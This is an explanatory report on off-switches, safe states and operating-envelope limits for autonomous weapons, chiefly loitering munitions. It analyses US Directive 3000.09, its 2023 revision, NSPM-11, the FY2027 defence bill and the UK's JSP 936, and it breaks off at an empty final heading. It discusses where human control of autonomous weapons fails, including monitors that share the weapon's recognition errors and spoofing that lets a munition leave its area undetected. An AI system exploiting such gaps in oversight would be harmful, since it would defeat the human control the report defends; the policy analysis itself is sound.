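# Off-switch and operating-envelope requirements for autonomous military systems

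## What it means to switch off a weapon and to bound its use

A weapon's off-switch is any means by which a person or device stops the weapon, or one of its functions, after it has gone into use. Its operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets, surroundings and enemy countermeasures within which it should work. Armed forces want both when software takes over part of finding and attacking targets. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose definitions much of the public debate has borrowed, combines the two in one rule. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

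"Switching off" a weapon and "bounding its use" can each mean several things. Switching a weapon off can mean stopping its motor while the warhead stays live, or disarming the warhead while the motor keeps running. Saying that a weapon works in rain can mean that its designers aimed for that, that testers flew it in rain, or that a commander permitted its use on a wet day.

### Three classes of weapon

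A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is a convenient example because it can take many forms. INSS's *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a survey from an Israeli security institute, gives take-off weights of 5 to 300 kilograms, warheads of 0.5 to 50 kilograms, and cruising speeds of 150 to 600 kilometres an hour. An ordinary homing missile has little time or space to search. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that the crew of a loitering munition may know what broad category of target it will attack but be unsure when and where.

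The Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous system should engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) labels these classes "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop", respectively, and notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

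Loitering munitions fall into all three classes. The Israeli Harpy, which homes in on enemy radar emissions, is arguably autonomous. A munition is operator-supervised if it finds its own targets while an operator watches over a radio link and can call off the attack. If the operator has to select the target on a screen before the munition attacks, it is semi-autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon does not need an off-switch that works after launch. The directive puts "fire and forget" munitions in this class, including those that lock on to a target only once they are in the air, if procedures make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it turns on. The classification therefore depends on a boundary of time and place. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how that boundary can fail. A brigade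 launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks, because the directive rules out treating a whole class of targets, or a particular model of tank, as a "specific target group" but does not specify how far a group can disperse and still count as one.

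### Four kinds of stop

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that operators have the ability to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible". It lists aborting, self-destructing, sterilising, disabling and rendering safe under that one heading, although they leave a weapon in very different conditions. A clearer division has four parts: cutting power, disabling one function, terminating an engagement, and destroying the vehicle or neutralising its warhead. These actions would have different results for, say, a small munition cruising at 150 kilometres an hour, 300 metres above the edge of a village, with its warhead armed.

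Cutting all power stops the motor, control surfaces, navigation and radio together. If the munition fell without gliding, it would fall for about eight seconds and land a little over 300 metres further on. With wings, it may glide well past that in an uncontrolled direction. The operator also stops receiving reports on its condition. Whether the result is an inert wreck or a live unexploded bomb depends on the fuze, the device that keeps a warhead safe until after launch and later sets it off. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* states that an electronic fuze without power is as safe as when it left the factory, while a mechanical fuze, once armed, stays armed permanently, even if the warhead fails to explode.

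Disabling one function leaves the rest running. An operator who turns off weapon release, or the software that picks targets, still has an aircraft in the air with explosive on board, and it has to come down somewhere before the battery runs out. Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025) describes one solution. The maker of the Rogue 1 munition told the trade publisher that its mechanical fuze lets the operator disarm the munition during or after flight, and that an indicator on the landed aircraft shows when soldiers may approach. This is hard to reconcile with Northrop Grumman's account of mechanical fuzes, and both companies are describing their own products. Disarming could also fail without anyone noticing, so the Department of Defense guide advises treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe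 state.

Terminating an engagement, or waving off, breaks off one attack. The munition pulls out of its dive and resumes circling, still armed and perhaps still searching. Unless the operator also changes its instructions, it may select the same target again or a worse one. The operator has little time to wave it off. A munition 500 metres from its target reaches it in 12 seconds at 150 kilometres an hour and in 3 seconds at 600.

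Destroying the vehicle is the most final way to stop it, but an explosion low over the village may cause the harm the operator wanted to prevent. Neutralising the warhead (called sterilising when the change is permanent) avoids the blast, but an airframe of several kilograms still falls on whatever is underneath. The guide calls for either method to work without damaging other unmanned systems nearby or creating unexploded ordnance.

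### Safe states

A safe state is the condition a system should enter when something stops it, such as landed, unarmed, or destroyed over empty ground. The Department of Defense guide gives two conflicting definitions. The glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. The main text defines it as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment, so armed weapons are unsafe in storage and transport but safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". A munition in flight would hardly ever meet the glossary's definition, so an aircraft designer can use only the second.

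How hard it is to reach a safe state depends on where the machine is and what it is doing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which becomes safe when someone switches it off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. It adds that in extreme cases, reaching a safe state may require deliberately destroying the system. A fixed-wing aircraft is harder to make safe than a car because it cannot stop in flight.

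*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states the requirement mathematically. For a given fault, let X<sub>safe</sub> be the set of conditions that respect the vehicle's safety limits, and let X<sub>MRC</sub> be its subset of "minimal-risk conditions", in which the vehicle may end its task. A valid fail-safe procedure brings the vehicle into X<sub>MRC</sub> within a finite time and keeps it inside X<sub>safe</sub> throughout. Both sets change with the fault, because a munition with a dead radio has options that one with a dead motor lacks. Cutting a munition's power over a village violates the second condition even if the wreckage turns out to be inert.

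A safe state chosen in advance can also be a poor one. The guide gives the example of an unmanned sea-craft whose steering cable snapped. The craft went into its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. Cutting power would have been a sensible way to stop the craft on the water, although it is dangerous in the air.

### The operating envelope

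A weapon's operating envelope has at least six dimensions: area, duration, target type, weather and terrain, communications, and enemy countermeasures. The Department of Defense directive addresses several of these in separate provisions rather than a single list. Its rule on breaking off attacks includes time and geographic area, and it requires a new senior review after any substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon's intended missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures. Bode and Watts want states to go further for loitering munitions by controlling duration, area and type of environment and banning autonomous targeting of human beings.

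These dimensions affect one another. A 30-minute limit with no limit on area would let a munition that cruises at 150 kilometres an hour end up 75 kilometres from its launcher. Range also affects communications. INSS puts the reach of a ground radio link at about 200 kilometres, while the longest-range munitions fly 2,500 kilometres. Once a weapon is beyond the reach of any link, no operator can stop it, and what it does next depends on its lost-link behaviour, the actions programmed for a loss of radio contact.

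Evidence about the envelope comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. The glossary of the 2021 guide gives the two words nearly opposite meanings, which is a reason to check what a test report measured before trusting its title. Suppose the specification says that the munition must recognise a tank from one kilometre away. Testers verify the munition by measuring how often it does so, and validate the specification by checking whether this ability is useful to soldiers whose enemy parks tanks under netting beside farm tractors.

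Two stages of testing supply the data. Developmental testing looks for faults that engineers can correct while they are still building the system. Operational testing puts the weapon into the hands of real users in realistic conditions, before and after it enters service. The directive requires both for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the tests are meant to show that the weapon functions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. In *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a report from NATO's munitions safety centre, Breiner and Ferran (2024) found that no existing safety programme was a sound match for loitering munitions, which crews can retrieve and whose flight paths nobody can set in advance.

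No programme can test everything. Even six dimensions with only five settings each produce 15,625 combinations. If a system completes 300 flights in one combination without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The Department of Defense guide states that finite testing may not reveal every possible outcome of an autonomous function, and that a system that keeps learning after its tests can invalidate them.

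### Four envelopes for one munition

A weapon's "envelope" may mean any of four sets of limits: those its designers aimed for, those supported by test evidence, those a commander has authorised for a mission, or those the machine enforces on itself. The table gives invented values of each for a single munition.

| Dimension | Designed | Tested | Authorised | Enforced by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
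| Area | Up to 75 km from launch | A desert range | A wooded valley, 6 km by 4 km | A circle of 4 km radius around the valley's centre |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 20-minute timer |
| Target type | Armoured vehicles | Two models of tank, without camouflage | One tank company seen that morning | Anything the software labels a tank |
| Weather and terrain | Rain, most terrain | Dry, open ground | Light rain, woodland | No check |
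| Communications | With or without a radio link | Link always present | Link required | Turns back after 30 seconds without a signal |
| Countermeasures | Jamming and decoys | One type of navigation jammer | None expected | No check |

The commander here has stayed within the munition's design but gone beyond its testing, because nobody has flown it over woodland or in rain. The directive forbids this, since it requires commanders to use such weapons in a manner consistent with both. The machine's limits are also looser than the commander's order. Its circle covers about 50 square kilometres, about twice the valley's 24, and its timer allows five extra minutes, or 12.5 kilometres of flight. The largest gap is in the row for targets. Only the commander's plan limits them to "the company seen that morning", and the software would accept any tank, including a friendly one.

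Real weapons show similar gaps. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the authorised envelope is narrower than the designed one. The Turkish Kargu-2 may show the reverse. Its maker, STM, says a human operator performs its precision strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya without a data connection to any operator. STM disputes the conclusion that the weapon acted autonomously.

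### Why each requirement needs the other

A boundary written in an order or a manual can't physically stop a weapon. Something has to turn the munition round when it reaches the end of the valley, and that mechanism is an off-switch whether a soldier or a timer operates it. Where no human can supervise a function, the Department of Defense guide proposes a "deterministic checkpoint" that keeps the complex software within set limits of time, space and movement. The checkpoint can be a simple piece of software that engineers can check thoroughly in advance. Engineers call the general method run-time assurance.

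Such a monitor can act only on what it can measure. It can enforce limits on duration and area with a clock and a position fix, unless an enemy interferes with satellite navigation. Limits on target type are much harder to enforce, because the monitor would have to reliably tell a tank from a tractor. If it uses the same recognition software as the weapon, it will make the same mistakes. Unless the designers add an independent sensor, a person who is watching has to stop the weapon.

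The ability to stop a weapon also matters more when there is less evidence of how it performs. A commander has some idea how often the weapon fails inside its tested envelope and can weigh that against the value of the target. No such figure exists outside the envelope, so the commander has to rely on being able to halt the weapon. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and all of these can push a weapon outside its tested envelope.

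But an off-switch, too, has been tested only under certain conditions. The guide therefore says designers should test the change from normal operation to the aborted state and keep the abort function separate from the AI software. The abort function may also need its own command channel, so that one fault cannot disable both the weapon's control and its off-switch. Jamming that takes a munition outside its tested conditions may also block the radio signal that orders it to stop.

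## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's rule on how far its forces may let machines choose targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service dates the most recent update to January 2023. It is departmental policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress.

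A replacement for the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and ordered annual reviews. In August the official list of such documents, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still dated the directive 25 January 2023, and no news of a replacement had emerged by early December. The department could have issued one without publishing it, but the 2023 text is the latest public version.

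### Finishing an attack within limits

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the 2023 directive requires a weapon system to finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else terminate it or obtain more input. The Department of Defense's 2012 version limited only the time. Suppose a commander gives a munition 15 minutes to find tanks in a valley, and in the tenth minute it drifts over the ridge and attacks a tank in the next valley. The attack would meet the 2012 time limit but break the 2023 rule. The 2023 text also adds "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include an order not to attack in fog.

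The 2012 directive required a weapon that could not finish in time to "seek" further input before continuing, and the 2023 directive also changed "seek" to "obtain". A munition with a jammed radio can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives, but because it cannot obtain any, the 2023 wording, read literally, requires it to terminate.

The 2012 version stated that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that weapons behave this way. The 2023 version weakened this to "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new phrase is more realistic, since no affordable number of test flights can rule out rare failures, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

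The directive also does not define "terminate". A munition terminates an engagement whether it destroys itself or pulls out of its dive and keeps circling with a live warhead. The directive leaves the choice of safe state to the designers and to the military's general safety standards. The rule also does little about mistaken targets. If the munition dives on a farm tractor in the fifth minute, in the middle of the valley, it is still within its limits of time and area.

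### Deactivating functions and the "Governable" principle

Paragraph 1.2.a(3)(c) of the directive requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This wording has not changed since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). It is one of the rules for human-machine interfaces, alongside a requirement for feedback on the system's status, and its stated purpose is to help operators make informed decisions about attacking targets.

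The directive calls for a procedure that lets a trained operator switch off a weapon's functions, but not necessarily the whole weapon. It doesn't set a time limit for the procedure to take effect or require it to work after launch. A checklist for turning off automatic target selection on the ground would satisfy the wording, but it wouldn't help an operator whose munition was already diving at the wrong target, such as a tractor.

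The "Governable" principle goes further by requiring the Department of Defense to build AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Because this covers deployed systems, a switch that works only before use is not enough. "Governable" is one of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed in October 2019. The secretary of defense adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and the department wrote them into the directive in 2023.

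The principle covers only AI capabilities, a term that the directive's glossary leaves undefined. A munition that homes on radar signals by comparing them with a stored list might contain no AI by most definitions. The principle also applies only to unintended behaviour. If the two sides agree a ceasefire while a munition is in the air, and the munition then destroys the radar that its crew sent it to destroy, it has behaved as intended, and the principle does not require the crew to be able to call it back.

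The adopted wording also leaves open whether a person or an automated mechanism does the disengaging. The board's 2019 proposal explicitly allowed either. The 2020 version dropped those words but did not require a human operator, so an automatic cut-out can plausibly satisfy it.

### Acceptable risk

Both versions of the directive require designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Both define failure broadly enough to include an enemy tricking the weapon, even if every part of it worked.

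In 2023 the department added a sentence explaining what "minimising" means. Designers have to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but they do not have to reach "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The sentence prevents an absurd result. The only weapon with no risk of hitting the wrong target is one that never fires, so no usable weapon could pass if "minimise" had its strict meaning. An engineer could also read "minimise" less strictly, as an instruction to keep cutting the risk until any further cut would spoil the weapon's usefulness. Under the 2023 definition, the engineer may stop earlier, once the risk is acceptable, even if it could easily be reduced further.

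The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk or reliability, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether a weapon that picks the wrong vehicle once in a hundred attacks would pass. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it ties the strictness of testing to the possible consequences of a mistake. That allows a higher error rate for a weapon hunting ships in empty ocean than for one hunting vehicles in a town.

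### Whether every autonomous weapon needs an abort link

An abort link is a live connection through which an operator can stop a weapon after launch. The directive plainly implies that operator-supervised weapons should have one, or something equivalent, because they are defined by an operator's ability to intervene in time. It is less clear whether other autonomous weapons need one.

The "Governable" principle supports reading the directive as requiring a communications link to deployed weapons, because the department cannot deactivate a misbehaving weapon if no signal can reach it. An automatic cut-out is a poor substitute because the faults that matter most are those the machine fails to notice. If its software has mistaken a school bus for a missile launcher, the same software will report no fault. The rule on deactivation procedures also supports this reading, since it covers every autonomous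 and semi-autonomous weapon, and the senior officials who approve a weapon must check that it complies shortly before it enters service. So does the general requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Several parts of the text count against this reading. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes operator-supervised systems but is "not limited to" them, so the drafters had in mind some weapons whose operators cannot override them. A separate category for supervised weapons would have little purpose if all autonomous weapons needed an abort link. It might still have some, because a supervised weapon's operator has to be able to act in time, while a general duty could require only an ability to act eventually. The rule on finishing attacks lets a weapon end an attack without an operator. The directive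 also lists jamming and degraded communications among the failures that designers must plan for, which would be odd if a weapon broke the rules whenever it lost its signal.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not settle the matter either, because an operator can exercise judgment when deciding to launch. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" and that this term never appears in the department's policy.

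The narrower reading fits the text better. An operator-supervised weapon needs a working means of intervention. Any other autonomous weapon needs limits it can enforce on itself, clear procedures for its operators and, if it uses AI, a mechanism, which may be automatic, for disengaging when it behaves in unintended ways.

The difference matters most for a weapon launched beyond radio range. For example, if a munition cruises at 150 kilometres an hour towards a search area 400 kilometres away, and its ground link reaches 200 kilometres, its operator can recall it for the first 80 minutes. It then flies out of contact for another 80 minutes before it begins a 20-minute search for a mobile radar.

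If the weapon finds nothing in 20 minutes, the directive clearly requires it to terminate the engagement, because it cannot obtain operator input. If it mistakes a crane for a radar inside the search area, the directive offers no remedy after launch, and the outcome depends on how well the designers and testers did their work. If an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, it may leave the area while its computer reports that it is still inside, and so break the rule without detecting the breach.

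On the broad reading, the department could field this munition only with a satellite relay or another long-range link. On the narrow reading, it could field the munition as it is if senior officials approved it. For such a weapon, the review before launch takes the place of an off-switch.

The 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that a human operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this requirement. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so a drone programmed to select and attack targets on its own when it loses contact still needs approval. The 2012 rule was broader because it also required designers to prevent a drone from doing this by accident.

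### The senior review

Three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories before formal development, and again before fielding. Formal development begins once the preliminary design is complete, or at a set milestone in the largest programmes. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports the officials. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the department created this group in the 2023 revision.

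The officials work through a different list at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
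| Ending an attack | The design keeps attacks within time, area and other limits, or else terminates or obtains input | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using it take account of the risk | No separate item |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
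| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training on the weapon's limits |
| Deactivation | No separate item | Operators have clear procedures |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Officials check the rule on ending an attack while the weapon is still a design, and the deactivation procedures when it is ready for service. The fielding list does not separately require them to check whether the finished weapon has broken off an attack at the edge of its area in tests, and the 2012 lists had the same gap. The general testing rules should produce that evidence, and a careful reviewer would ask for it.

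A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the original's that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, if officials had approved a munition for attacking tanks in open desert, a version for attacking lorries in towns would need a new review.

Software changes are harder to judge because the directive does not explain when a series of small updates adds up to a substantially different algorithm. The fielding list requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, and an armed force facing a new decoy might want to retrain its target recognition every week. Requiring three senior signatures for every update would make rapid reprogramming impossible, but if no update needed them, the weapon in service after a year could have little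 in common with the one the officials approved.

The list of triggers does not include changes to communications, although removing a munition's radio link would change who can stop it more than most software updates would. A reviewer could treat the removal as a change of environment or mission, and a weapon that was exempt because an operator supervised it would lose that exemption. Whether an already approved offensive weapon needed a new review would depend on how the officials described the scope of its approval.

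### Exclusions, exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Its rules on terminating attacks and deactivating functions therefore do not apply to these systems, though other policies may. The directive leaves mines to separate rules, even though a mine can explode without an operator choosing its victim.

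The distinction between weapons and unarmed systems is becoming harder to maintain. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after Trump ordered the update, proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system. Such software combines sensor reports, picks targets, decides when to strike and assigns the strike to an available drone or missile. If reviewers examine only the drone, they could approve one with dependable limits and an off-switch but miss faults in the server software that chooses its targets. Treating the software as a weapon would bring it under the same requirements, but would also raise the question of what to switch off when one program directs many weapons.

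Other weapons fall under the directive but do not need the senior review. They are:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also only against materiel;
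- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic jammers.

The exemption for defensive weapons has a practical basis. A ship's gun may have seconds to hit an incoming missile, the missile is usually easy to distinguish from other objects nearby, and an operator can watch and intervene. A gun that selected people as targets would not be exempt, so the directive would require the senior review but would not forbid the weapon. The restriction to materiel does not fully protect people, however, because a piloted aircraft is arguably materiel.

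The 2023 revision widened the exemption, which in 2012 covered only the defence of crewed installations and crewed platforms. It added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that protect a base from another location over a network. The argument for the original exemption was that some risk from a fast automatic weapon was acceptable to save the lives of people under attack, and this argument is weaker when the weapon is defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel.

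The directive largely leaves it to the organisation that wants a weapon to judge first whether the weapon is exempt from approval. Heads of the armed services and agencies must submit any weapon that needs approval, and the working group advises them on whether a weapon needs it only if they ask. The department's guidance must require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2023 text made a waiver easier to request. The 2012 version required the request to come from two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The 2023 version lists three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman, so one official is enough. The clause sets no expiry date and does not require a review after the emergency.

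The 2012 waiver clause expressly left the legal review in force. The 2023 clause has no such exception, but this probably makes little difference, because a separate paragraph requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The basic rules on terminating attacks and on deactivation likewise stay in force under a waiver. The waiver removes the requirement that three senior officials confirm, before troops use the weapon, that it follows those rules.

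### What is known about reviews, and the dispute over the directive

Little public information exists about reviews under the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that as of March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, no weapon had been required to undergo a review. When the outlet asked again in September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

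The 2019 figure has more than one possible explanation. The directive's review may have discouraged developers from building anything but semi-autonomous and defensive weapons. They may also have read the exemptions generously, or had no autonomous weapon far enough along to submit. The department has released no figures since then, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons it has approved, rejected, exempted or granted a waiver.

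Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, defended the directive as a set of conditions rather than a ban. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A later Breaking Defense article quoted him as saying that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this one does not cover science and technology research. A laboratory can therefore build and fly an autonomous weapon without senior approval, as long as the work stops short of formal development and operational use. Before the revision, CSIS quoted Horowitz as saying that the directive's "fundamental approach" was sound. CSIS itself called the senior review "incredibly rigorous".

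In an analysis written with the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy but drew the opposite conclusion. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, acknowledged that the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes in place, but called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

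The directive's text supports the point about scope. In disputing whether the process is strict enough, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. Horowitz defends the process by arguing that the department examines dangerous weapons closely before it uses them. Human Rights Watch argues that a good process is insufficient because some weapons should not exist, however carefully officials examine them. The lack of published reviews weakens Horowitz's argument more than Human Rights Watch's, because it is hard to believe that a process is rigorous without seeing an example of it at work.

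Horowitz describes the changes as minor. That is fair for the overall structure, which kept the same classes of weapon and the same two-stage review, but it understates some of the details. The limit on area and the duty to obtain input tightened the rules on ending an attack, while the new exemption for defending drones and the easier waiver loosened the review.

### The overdue update and the 2027 defence bill

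NSPM-11 gives some indication of what an updated directive would contain. It requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take "corrective action" where necessary. This partly overlaps with the "Governable" principle. "Corrective action" is vaguer than disengaging or deactivating, and could mean changing a weapon's software after its mission. The duty to monitor is potentially stricter than the principle. If the update applied it to each weapon in flight, the munition that spends its last 100 minutes out of contact would need a longer-range link.

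The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is a sensible engineering goal, because conditions in war rarely stay within those tested. But the current directive requires commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their design and testing, and a commander who believed that a weapon was robust in this sense might feel freer to use it beyond its tested envelope. The memorandum also aims to stop commercial suppliers from disabling AI that the armed forces depend on, which is separate from whether an operator can disable it.

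The directive, a "relatively obscure" document, is now at the centre of a fierce debate in Washington over the use of AI in military operations, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, with a detailed section on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the section's language to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

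The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spelled out what it would require. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. The draft would write the senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

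These terms would change the answer to the question about abort links. The 2023 directive requires a guaranteed means of human intervention only for the operator-supervised class, but the committee's draft would extend supervision to all the systems it covers. A lawyer might argue that an automatic timer is a "method of termination", but it would be much harder to argue that a munition beyond radio range allows for supervision or manual control. The draft nonetheless urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave new duties to the Pentagon's operational test office, for which the administration had proposed a budget cut of two-thirds.

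*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. Committee drafts often change in negotiations between the two chambers, so the June provisions are evidence of what senators wanted, not of what the law will require. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Under the 2023 directive, these weapons can avoid the senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base, a crewed platform or a deployed uncrewed vehicle.

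The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its planners want it to have acquisition powers like those of an armed service. The current directive applies to every combatant command, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons with safeguards, testing them and submitting them for review. If the new command starts buying its own autonomous weapons, an updated directive would have to specify whether the commander takes on these responsibilities.

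## British and NATO rules and the legal review of weapons

British forces apply one general policy to military artificial intelligence, from personnel software to autonomous weapons. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the principles of the ministry's policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), into instructions for staff. JSP 936 expressly covers software that helps commanders make decisions, which the US directive on autonomy in weapons does not clearly cover. It should therefore apply to AI in the Digital Targeting Web, a planned British network. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* says the network must connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces.

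JSP 936 may not cover older automatic weapons. It distinguishes autonomous systems, which choose between courses of action, from automated ones, which carry out only pre-programmed actions. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, notes that Britain operates the Phalanx air-defence gun, one of a class of weapons that respond to incoming threats faster than a human can. The policy does not cover Phalanx if the gun's software counts as automation and not AI.

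Part 1 of the policy is public. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's science laboratory, describes Part 2 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not available to the general public. In Part 1, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry committed to reviewing the text at least every two years, but no version later than November 2024 appears to be public.

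### The conditions of use

JSP 936 calls the operating envelope an "operational design domain", a term from driverless-car engineering. Teams must define it and explain it to the system's operators and the people responsible for its risks. The "approved" domain is the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance, so approval should not extend beyond the conditions tested.

The policy also requires physical or software limits on where the system operates, how long it runs or what it can do. Teams must test the AI across the whole domain, including its edges, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. Once the system is in use, someone must monitor the surroundings often enough to know that they still match the domain. For example, if a robot is approved only for dry farmland, someone must notice when heavy rain turns the fields to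 mud.

Teams set their own performance targets and provide more evidence where failure would be more dangerous. If AI replaces people or older equipment, the target may be "globally at least equivalent" performance. Read literally, that would let a self-driving lorry pass if it had fewer accidents overall than human drivers, even if it had more at night. A separate limit on night driving would deal with the problem.

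Training data can also come from the wrong environment. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Under JSP 936, the ministry must establish where such data came from and should check that it is relevant to the intended domain. Thousands of images of armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields are useful training data for a war in similar terrain, but much less useful for one in a desert.

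### Human control and shutdown

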